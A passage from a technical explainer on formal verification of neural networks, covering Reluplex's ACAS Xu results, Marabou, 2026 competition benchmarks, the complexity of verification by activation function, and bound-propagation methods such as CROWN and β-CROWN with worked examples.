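| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is not the worst-rated advice | 36 | holds on 1, violated on 35 | 23 h | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advice is not "clear" | 42 | holds on all | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
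| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower than the drone: the advice is not "clear" | 42 | holds on all | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: the advice is "clear" | 1 | holds | 50 h | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
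| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: the advice is weak left or "clear" | 1 | violated | 11 h | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: the advice is strong left | 1 | holds | 28 h | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advice strong left: the advice is "clear" | 1 | holds | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. That is slow, but Reluplex made far fewer splits than the 2^300 combinations possible in principle. Property 6, which took the most computation on any single network, needed only about half a million splits. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, so Reluplex settled most ReLUs without splitting on them.

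Verification time depends strongly on the size of the input region. Property 3 covers a strip of airspace 300 feet deep almost straight ahead of the drone, and it took about 11 minutes per network on average. Property 1 allows the intruder to be in any direction at any distance beyond 55,948 feet (more than ten miles), and it took about 2.7 hours for each network that Reluplex settled. Property 7, the only single-network property that timed out, has the broadest region, with every direction, every heading and all distances up to 60,760 feet.

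Properties 3 and 4 exclude three of the 45 networks, those for encounters where the previous advice was "clear" and the aircraft have at least a minute left before they lose vertical separation. Presumably "clear" can still be sensible advice in those encounters, even with an intruder straight ahead.

### When a violation is acceptable

Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 failures of property 2 because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. All 36 networks they tested are for cases where that advice was a turn, so a network may still favour continuing the turn when the intruder is more than ten miles away. Property 2 describes what a sensible adviser would do with no history, so it doesn't allow for this bias.

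Property 8 shows a way to state this correctly. It also concerns a network whose previous advice was a turn, but it explicitly allows the network to repeat that advice. When the property failed anyway, Katz and colleagues treated the counterexample as a real error. The network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, simulations had already pointed to the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

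A counterexample shows only that the network and the property disagree. Someone who knows the system has to decide which of them is wrong, and this is much easier with a reference such as the lookup table. Explaining away a violation after the fact is also risky, because the bias towards repeating advice is only a tendency. For example, property 10 holds on a network whose previous advice was a strong left turn, and that network always advises "clear" for a distant intruder. It would be more careful to state exactly when repeated advice is acceptable and verify that as a new property.

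### Robustness at five points

Reluplex can also check local robustness. Katz and colleagues took one ACAS Xu network and five arbitrary inputs, and asked whether the advice stays the same when each input value changes by at most δ. These are the results for three of the five points:

| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | holds, 57 s | holds, 1 s | holds, 6 s |
| 0.025 | holds, 609 s | holds, 53 s | holds, 221 s |
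| 0.05 | violated, 24 s | holds, 99 s | holds, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | violated, 239 s | holds, 436 s | holds, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | violated, 135 s | holds, 863 s | holds, 14,560 s |

Point 2 was robust at all five sizes, and the limit for point 4 was between 0.025 and 0.05. Repeatedly halving the interval would locate such a limit to any desired precision.

At point 5, a tenfold increase in δ raised the verification time from 6 seconds to about four hours. A larger neighbourhood leaves more ReLUs unstable, so there are more cases to rule out. At point 1, finding the violations took less time than the hardest proof, because a single counterexample ends the search.

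Katz and colleagues note that the acceptable δ differs from point to point. The network's advice has to change somewhere, and for an input close to such a boundary, a small change to the input is enough to change the advice. A failed robustness check at that point need not indicate a fault in the network.

### Marabou

Clark Barrett and Guy Katz, who helped create Reluplex, later developed its successor, Marabou. It accepts many more kinds of network, including convolutional ones, and supports some activation functions with no straight pieces. Its team explains in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou combines its own convex optimisation procedure with bound computations and divides hard queries into parts that run in parallel.

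Researchers have used Marabou beyond benchmarks. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a study that used it to search for infinite loops in the behaviour of a real robot navigation system. The paper also claims that Marabou performs on a par with state-of-the-art tools. However, an older version was by far the slowest tool on the ACAS Xu questions in the 2021 pyNeVer comparison, which came from the makers of a competing tool.

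Marabou entered 11 benchmarks in the 2024 competition, including ACAS Xu. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools for 2025, and Marabou is not among them. It is also not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition.

### The same networks in 2026

The competition still uses the original ACAS Xu networks and properties. The only difference is that it checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Together with the six properties that are each checked on a single network, this makes 186 instances.

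Three tools settled all 186 instances within the 116-second limit in 2026: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, and Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built with an AI coding assistant. All three found that the property holds in 139 instances and is violated in 47. Nine of the thirteen entrants settled at least 95%, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the good tools.

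Reluplex had settled 166 of these instances in 2017, with 130 proofs and 36 violations. If those answers were right, then of the 20 instances on which it timed out or was not run, nine hold and eleven are violated. In that case, at least 35 of the 47 violations are the failures of property 2 that Katz and colleagues considered acceptable, so a "violated" result in this benchmark usually does not indicate a defect in the network.

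PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances in less than three seconds. The instances are probably in order of property, in which case these are property 1 on the 45 networks. Reluplex took 110 hours on that property, with four timeouts.

Better hardware explains some of this, but the methods have also changed. On small networks, PyRAT divides the input region instead of splitting on neurons, and Kaulen and colleagues describe both kinds of splitting for α,β-CROWN. Halving the range of each of the five inputs gives only 32 smaller boxes, and each box usually has fewer unstable neurons than the whole region. Dividing the input region works much less well for images, which have thousands of inputs.

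Some kind of splitting is still necessary even here. SuperSimple, the baseline that uses bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 instances that hold, although it found 38 of the 47 violations.

### Properties that involve two copies

Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input. Katz and colleagues also tried a stronger version that covers all inputs at once, which they call global robustness. It requires that for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ whose values differ by at most δ, each output of the network differs by at most ε:

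‖x₁ − x₂‖∞ ≤ δ implies |N(x₁)ⱼ − N(x₂)ⱼ| ≤ ε for every output j.

To check global robustness, a verifier places two copies of the network side by side and adds constraints that link their inputs. An ACAS Xu network then has 600 ReLUs instead of 300. The inputs also range over the full domain, so far more of the ReLUs are unstable. Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

Monotonicity has the same form. To check that a larger value of some input never lowers an output, a verifier compares two runs of the network whose inputs are ordered accordingly. The competition's older query format could not express such questions directly, whereas VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a property to mention several networks, or the same network more than once. The 2026 competition added two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in the new format, with 50 instances each and a limit of about 100 seconds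 per instance:

| Tool | Isomorphic: holds | Isomorphic: violated | Monotonic: violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

Every monotonicity instance was violated. These results show that tools can find counterexamples to such properties, but they include no proof of monotonicity for these networks.

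The isomorphic benchmark, which appears to compare pairs of networks with the same structure, is closer to the problem Reluplex could not solve. α,β-CROWN produced 46 proofs on it, each in under two minutes. How much harder these proofs are than those of 2017 depends on the input regions they cover. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description from the benchmark's proposers, so it is unclear whether any of the 46 covers the full range of inputs, as global robustness would require.

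## How the activation function sets the difficulty of the problem in theory

Reluplex always reaches an answer if it has enough time, while NeVer's refinement loop may run forever. Much of this difference comes from the activation functions they handle.

Complexity theory makes such comparisons precise by classifying problems according to what the best possible algorithm could do. A problem is in P, or solvable in polynomial time, if some algorithm solves every instance in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most experts believe none exists, but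 this is unproven. A problem is decidable if some algorithm settles every instance, however long that takes.

For a verifier, the "yes" answer is a violation.

| Activation function | Difficulty of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| None | polynomial time |
| ReLU, sign | decidable, NP-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh, one hidden layer | decidable |
| Sigmoid or tanh, any depth | unknown; decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer |
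| ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, with a tolerance | decidable, NP-complete |

Tanh is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, but it runs from −1 to 1. Tarski's problem is an open question in logic, explained below.

### No activation function

A network without activation functions is a single weighted sum, so finding a violating input is a linear program if linear inequalities describe both the input region and the violation. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs have existed since 1979. Checking local robustness for a classifier with ten classes takes nine linear programs, one for each wrong class.

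If the property could be any logical combination of inequalities, verification would be NP-complete even for a network that just copies its input. Katz and colleagues avoided this in their proof for ReLU networks by allowing only a list of inequalities that must all hold, so the difficulty they found comes from the network.

### ReLU: a finite number of cases

As in Reluplex's worst case, splitting on all n ReLUs leaves at most 2^n linear programs, so the problem is decidable.

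Bollig proves this for a much larger class of properties. He writes each ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output y as the formula

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z),

which belongs to linear real arithmetic, a logic of linear inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". This logic can express, for example, that a network sorts its inputs, or that every possible output comes from some input. To decide whether a formula is true, Bollig writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds a simple machine that reads the strings column by column, adding with a carry as in school arithmetic. A finite check then determines whether the machine accepts any string at all. The construction shows that an algorithm exists, and he does not claim that it is an efficient one.

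Many of the 2^n combinations may be impossible. In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along one flat boundary in the input space, and n such boundaries create at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k boundaries out of n. The running example has one input and two ReLUs, so it has at most three regions, which are the three rows of its table. With five inputs and 300 ReLUs in a single layer, the limit is about 2 × 10^10, compared with 2 × 10^90 for all combinations. For a fixed number of inputs the limit is polynomial in n, so verification takes polynomial time for these shallow networks.

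Depth removes this protection. The function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of t doubles the number of straight pieces. Twenty copies in a row use only 40 ReLUs and one input, but have more than a million pieces.

### Why finding a violation is NP-complete

The first half of the two-part proof shows that the problem is in NP, since anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network once. For this check to be fast, some violating input must have a reasonable number of digits. If any violation exists, such an input does too, because with the on/off states fixed, the violating inputs are the solutions of a linear program, and a linear program that has a solution has one with a reasonable number of digits.

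The second half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn such a formula into a ReLU network and a property that the network violates exactly when such an assignment exists, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

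The network takes one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has three building blocks, or gadgets:

- Negation: 1 − x.
- Clause: 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are the three literals. This is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise, because the flat part of the ReLU stops the result from rising above 1 when several literals are true.
- Conjunction: the sum of all clause outputs. With n clauses, it equals n only if every clause is true.

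The formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c) is true whenever the three variables are not all the same. If s = a + b + c, the first clause gives 1 − max(0, 1 − s). The literals of the second clause add up to 3 − s, so it gives 1 − max(0, s − 2).

| a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
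| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first four rows cover all assignments because the order of the variables doesn't matter here. The sum reaches 2 exactly when the formula is true.

The last row is a problem, because a verifier searches over real numbers. If every input is 1/2, every literal is 1/2 too, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the network gives full marks to any 3-SAT formula, including those with no solution. The construction therefore needs another gadget to exclude such inputs. One that works is

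ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which for x between 0 and 1 is the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring it to be at most ε leaves only inputs within ε of 0 or 1.

The original proof instead uses max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition allows every x between 0 and 1, because the expression is 0 in the middle of that interval and never exceeds ε at either end. Requiring the expression to equal ε would fix the gadget by allowing only the inputs 0 and 1, and the theorem itself is unaffected.

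If inputs may be off by up to ε, the target for the sum has to drop from n to n(1 − ε). A false clause can contribute up to 3ε, so a false assignment can score up to n − 1 + 3ε. This is below the target when ε is less than 1/(n + 3), which is 1/5 for two clauses. With ε = 0.1, the target is 1.8, and setting all three inputs to 0.1 gives 1.3, so the network correctly rejects it. With ε = 0.25, the target is 1.5, and setting all three to 0.25 gives 1.75, so the network wrongly accepts it.

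This network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, for a total of eight in the example, and they all fit in one hidden layer. The problem is therefore NP-complete even with a single hidden layer, as long as the number of inputs can grow.

The same argument is simpler for the sign function, because a first layer of sign neurons turns any real input into 1 or −1 without an extra gadget. The neuron sign(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + 2) then outputs −1 only if all three literals are −1. The problem also remains decidable and in NP, because each sign neuron has two cases, like a ReLU.

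### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

Analyzing a sigmoid network exactly requires reasoning about the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison is true. No one knows whether such an algorithm exists for statements that also use the exponential function, a question that has been open since the 1950s.

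Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected this question to verification. One direction is short and builds on earlier work. The equation y = σ(x) means the same as

(exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x),

so any question about a sigmoid network is also a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. An algorithm for his problem would settle them all.

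The other direction starts from a verifier that always gives a correct answer and uses it to solve Tarski's problem. This is harder because a network only multiplies by fixed weights, whereas Tarski's statements can multiply any two variables. Isac and colleagues fill the gap with a third activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), in three steps:

1. They construct the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x, because all the other logarithms cancel. At x = 1/2, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, the logarithm of 1/2. A network cannot compute an inverse such as σ⁻¹(x) directly, but the query can ask for a number a with σ(a) = x. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x.
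2. They construct multiplication. For positive numbers, c = a·b exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and separate cases cover zero and negative numbers.
3. They combine the two to construct exp(1/(1 + x²)). The logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that an algorithm for statements with this bounded function would also give one for the full exponential.

The equivalence holds for networks that may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU. NLReLU is uncommon, and Isac and colleagues leave proving the equivalence without it to future work. For ordinary sigmoid networks, they have proved only that verification is decidable if Tarski's problem is, so verification could still be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

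There are reasons to expect a positive answer to both. Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that Tarski's problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven but widely believed statement in number theory, is true. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer. NeVer was built for such networks, so some algorithm can settle every question NeVer accepts, even though NeVer's own loop may not.

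Adding the sine function as well makes real arithmetic undecidable. The sine is zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points, so formulas can define the whole numbers, whose arithmetic is undecidable. A bounded region contains only finitely many of these points, so the result does not carry over directly to a network with sine neurons and bounded inputs.

### What a tolerance buys

For a sigmoid network, the properties that are hard to verify are those where an output comes very close to the limit. The network s(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1/2) from the NeVer section has a maximum of about 0.1244 for x between −1 and 1. Suppose the property is that s(x) never exceeds 0.13. The slope of a sigmoid is always between 0 and 1/4, so the slope of s is always between −1/4 and 1/4. If s is evaluated at 201 points spaced 0.01 apart, every other input is within 0.005 of one of them, and its output differs from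 the output at that point by at most 0.00125. No output can therefore exceed about 0.1257, which proves the property.

(The same 201 points proved nothing about the ReLU network g in the first section, because its slope reaches 50. The possible error is then 0.25, too much for a limit of 0.6.)

If the limit equals the true maximum, no grid is fine enough, just as no box was narrow enough for NeVer. Adding a tolerance ε removes this obstacle, because either answer is then acceptable when the maximum is within ε of the limit. A finite grid is then enough for any activation function with a bounded slope, so the problem becomes decidable without an answer to Tarski's question.

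Allowing a tolerance does not make verification easy. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the approximate problem is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks, so a tolerance puts the two in the same complexity class. In practice, the tolerance often makes little difference. An engineer who needs an output below 0.6 and can accept a small safety margin can use the verifier to prove that the output stays below 0.59.

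The earlier result concerns reachability, which asks for the largest or smallest value that a single output can take. Isac and colleagues show that this is no real restriction, because a few extra neurons can build any logical combination of linear inequalities on the outputs into the network itself. The new network has one output, which can reach 0 or more exactly when the original property has a violation:

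- An inequality such as y − 0.3 ≥ 0 becomes a neuron that computes y − 0.3.
- "A and B", for neurons with outputs p and q, becomes −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q). This is 0 if neither p nor q is negative, and below 0 otherwise.
- "Not A" becomes −p − e, where e is an additional input between 0 and 1 that must be greater than 0.

To ask whether the running example f can produce an output of at least 0.3 but less than 0.4, the new output is

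−ReLU(0.3 − y) − ReLU(y − 0.4 + e), with y = f(x).

At x = 0.35 and e = 0.05 this is 0, so the answer is yes. At x = 0.4 it is −e, which is negative for every allowed e, as it should be.

The number of added neurons is proportional to the length of the property. The construction also works for properties of several networks, such as whether two networks always agree. With a tolerance, though, an approximate answer cannot distinguish "less than 0.4" from "at most 0.4", because the new output at x = 0.4 approaches 0 as e shrinks.

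### Limited precision and feedback

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, which makes the number of possible inputs finite but does not necessarily make verification easier. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantized networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard when the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, includes all of NP and is probably larger.

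Other extensions make the problem undecidable. Isac and colleagues list certain graph neural networks, which take a set of connected points as input, and some questions about how a system controlled by a ReLU network changes over time. Bollig's notes add recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length by feeding their state back in at each step. The proofs for ReLU networks depend on a fixed number of neurons, each used once.

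### NP-complete instances in the competition

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned the 3-SAT construction into a competition benchmark called SAT ReLU. It contains 100 random formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, each encoded as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 ReLUs. The benchmark is mainly meant to catch bugs in verifiers, since the correct answer to every instance is known in advance.

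Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT from George Mason University and Bright from the University of Kent. These are their results and those of five other entrants, including CORA from the Technical University of Munich:

| Tool | Holds (of 50) | Violated (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
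| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |

With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, so the successful tools cannot have tried them all. NP-completeness concerns how worst-case solving time grows with instance size, which a hundred instances of limited size cannot test, so the tools' success does not contradict it.

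Random formulas are also usually far from the worst case. Almost any formula with few clauses per variable has many solutions, while contradictions appear quickly when there are many clauses. The hardest random formulas are in between, at around 4.3 clauses per variable, and specialised SAT solvers solve even those in well under a second when there are only 100 variables.

Verifiers can benefit from the same shortcuts. If a and b are both 0 in the clause (a or b or c), the clause can only reach its target if c is 1. A verifier can find this by tightening the bounds, without another split, and the new value of c may settle other clauses. Some of the success could also come from tuning, since teams can adjust their tools to each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future competitions.

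Violations were again easier to find than proofs. Of the thirteen entrants, eight found all 50 violations, but only five proved all 50 properties that hold.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows that difficulty also depends on how a network is written. Its authors rewrite networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. A simple way to do this uses the identity

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

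which holds for every z and c. If z is always between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) is simply z and needs no split. Replacing it with the right-hand side for c = 2 gives the same output but introduces two unstable neurons. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, which include some of the original networks. PyRAT solved 94.

The theoretical ranking of activation functions also does not predict the competition results. The ml4acopf benchmark checks predictions about electrical power grids, and its networks contain sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines as well as ReLUs. No theorem guarantees that an exact verifier for such networks exists, but α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances. It settled 152 of 180 on the CORA benchmark, whose networks use only ReLUs, which makes their verification decidable. The comparison is rough, because CORA's proposers set short time limits. Approximate bounds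 are enough for a proof when the true maximum is well away from the threshold being checked, so the verifier never has to resolve the near ties that make sigmoid networks hard in theory.

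## ReLU image classifiers: bounding the output and splitting cases

A ReLU network has finitely many on/off combinations, but usually far too many to check one at a time. The leading verifiers avoid checking most of them by first computing bounds on the output, then splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Image classifiers are the standard test for this method. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, too many for verifiers to divide up the input region as they do for ACAS Xu.

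For a classifier, the verifier bounds the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of some other class. If every margin stays positive throughout the neighbourhood of a picture, the label cannot change there. Each margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so a verifier can treat it as the single output of a network, like f in the running example.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

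Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the question as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only an unstable neuron, whose input z lies between a lower bound l below 0 and an upper bound u above 0, needs a binary variable a. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

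With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z. In the worst case the solver has to try both values of every a, so the cost depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons and much less on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on classifiers of handwritten digits, where each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could change by up to 0.1:

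| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Wrong digits ruled out early (of 9) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for tight bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost forty times as long as the other. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs, yet it took less time than the slower small one. Unstable neurons explain only part of the differences in solving time. The solver took longest on the last network, where the initial bounds could not rule out any of the nine wrong digits, so it had to consider all of them.

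Tight values of l and u were essential. Tjeng and colleagues first computed quick-to-compute bounds, then solved linear programs only for neurons that those bounds had not shown to be stable. On the small network with 121 unstable neurons, the solver explored fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image on average, although 121 binary variables allow about 10^36 combinations. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean time rose from 3.5 seconds to about 77 minutes.

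For this network, they could determine whether each test image was misclassified or had a misclassified neighbour. Exactly 4.38% were or did. A standard attack had found 4.11%, and the best earlier proofs had only shown that the figure was at most 5.82%. They also verified a network with 107,496 ReLUs on small colour pictures, reaching the time limit on 0.31% of them. However, that network misclassifies 73% of unaltered test pictures, so the result is stronger evidence that the verifier can handle large networks than that it can handle usable ones.

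### From intervals to triangles

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation to get l and u. It passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) with x between −1 and 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1/2. The upper bound on f is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, which is too loose to prove the limit of 0.6.

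Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent, so they include the case where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. No input produces this case, because the first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 1/2. To track this dependence, a verifier needs bounds expressed in terms of x.

The mixed-integer encoding provides them. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits on y meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

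y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this upper line forms the triangle that star-set tools also use. Loose bounds on z make the resulting bound on f much weaker. With l = −1,000 and u = 1,000 for the first neuron, the upper line would be (z + 1,000)/2, and the bound on f would be about 500.

With the correct l and u, a linear program over the two triangles bounds f by 0.75. Solving linear programs for a large network is slow, however. CROWN, a method from 2018, is cheaper because it replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line,

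y ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1.

This is valid for every such α, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

### Working backwards from the output

With one upper and one lower line per neuron, CROWN can replace the whole network with a single linear function of the input. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe the procedure, which for an upper bound goes as follows:

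1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron's output with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each neuron's input with its weighted sum over the previous layer, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The result has the form A·x + c. If each input can differ from its value in x₀ by at most ε, the largest possible value is

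A·x₀ + ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …) + c.

For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles and the middle term changes sign.

In the running example, the first neuron has weight 1 and gets its upper line, (x + 1)/2. The second has weight −1 and gets its lower line, α(x − 1/2). This gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 1/2) = (1/2 − α)x + 1/2 + α/2.

Over the interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most |1/2 − α| + 1/2 + α/2:

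| α | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

Every row is a correct bound, but some are much looser than others. A natural rule is to pick the α that leaves the least area between a neuron's two lines. For the second neuron, whose input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, this rule gives α = 0, and the bound is no tighter than the interval bound. The best α depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

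α-CROWN therefore adjusts α by following the gradient of the bound, the same technique that trains networks. A large network has a separate α for each unstable neuron, and the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time without losing soundness. The best value here is α = 1/2, which gives 0.75, the same as the linear program. No choice of α gets below 0.6, so this relaxation alone cannot prove the property.

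The lines also depend on the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. To find these bounds, the verifier treats each hidden layer as the output of a shorter network and runs the same procedure on it. A twenty-layer network therefore needs many runs. The first layer does not need one, because interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds there when each input varies independently within its own range.

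### Splitting a neuron

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits on an unstable neuron and bounds each case separately. The first neuron of the running example switches at x = 0:

- For x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. The input of the second is at most −1/2, so it outputs 0 as well, and f(x) = 0.
- For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x. The second is still unstable, which leaves f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1/2), and α = 1 gives 1/2.

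Both bounds are below 0.6, so the property holds. The second neuron never needed a split.

Branch and bound repeats this on a larger scale. The verifier keeps a pool of open subproblems, takes one out, splits it on an unstable neuron and computes new bounds for both parts. If the bound proves the property for a part, the verifier discards that part. Otherwise, it adds the part to the pool. If the pool becomes empty, the property holds everywhere.

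As with Reluplex, the search must end, because each split makes one ReLU exactly linear, and a subproblem with no unstable neurons left is an ordinary linear program. The search is not guaranteed to end in the extension by Shi and colleagues to curved activation functions.

If the search runs out of time, the loosest bound among the open subproblems is still valid for the whole region. For some purposes, a proof that f never exceeds 0.75 may be enough.

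### How β carries the splits along

Plain CROWN has a problem with splits. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron instead and looks at the part where x ≥ 1/2. There the second neuron outputs exactly x − 1/2, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 1/2) = 1 − x/2.

CROWN evaluates this over the original box, from −1 to 1, and gets 1.5, which is worse than before the split. The maximum occurs at x = −1, which is outside this part. In an example this small, the verifier could shrink the box, but in a deep network, a condition such as "this neuron is active" usually describes a complicated region of the input space that no box matches.

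Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by building the condition into the bound. In the part with x ≥ 1/2, the term x − 1/2 is never negative, so adding a non-negative multiple of it keeps the upper bound valid:

f(x) ≤ 1 − x/2 + β(x − 1/2), for any β ≥ 0.

At β = 1/2 the x terms cancel, and the bound drops from 1.5 to 0.75. β is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that turns a constraint into a term of the function to be optimised. Each split neuron has its own β, and the verifier tunes the β's together with the α's using gradients.

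The bound of 0.75 is what a linear program would give for this part if l and u stayed the same. But β-CROWN can improve l and u as well. The input of the first neuron is x, and in this part

x ≥ x − β(x − 1/2),

where the right-hand side equals 1/2 if β = 1. The first neuron is therefore active throughout, and f is exactly 1/2. The same steps also reduce the bound to 1/2 in the other part, where x ≤ 1/2. Wang and colleagues report that tuning the intermediate bounds in this way generally beats the usual linear programs, which keep l and u fixed.

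Completeness also depends on using the split conditions when computing bounds. Suppose a verifier has split both neurons and reached the impossible case where the first is off (x ≤ 0) and the second is on (x ≥ 1/2). The output formula is then 1/2 − x, and plain CROWN bounds it by 1.5. The verifier cannot finish, because there is nothing left to split and no counterexample to find. Adding β(x − 1/2) with β = 1 lowers the bound to 0, which settles this case. With multipliers for both conditions, the verifier can make the bound arbitrarily low, which shows that the case contains no inputs.

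### Choosing splits and adding cuts

The order of splits matters. With fixed l and u, splitting the first neuron of the running example finishes the proof, whereas splitting the second leaves a bound of 0.75 on both sides. Wang and colleagues tested two rules for choosing which neuron to split. One makes a quick estimate of the improvement from splitting each neuron and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. The other computes actual bounds for a few of the most promising candidates and picks the best.

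Cutting planes reduce the need for splits. The triangle describes each neuron separately, so the relaxation allows combinations of outputs that no real input produces. A cutting plane is an additional linear inequality that every real computation satisfies but some of these false combinations don't. If y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two neurons and a₁ is the binary variable of the first, then

y₁ − y₂ ≤ a₁/2

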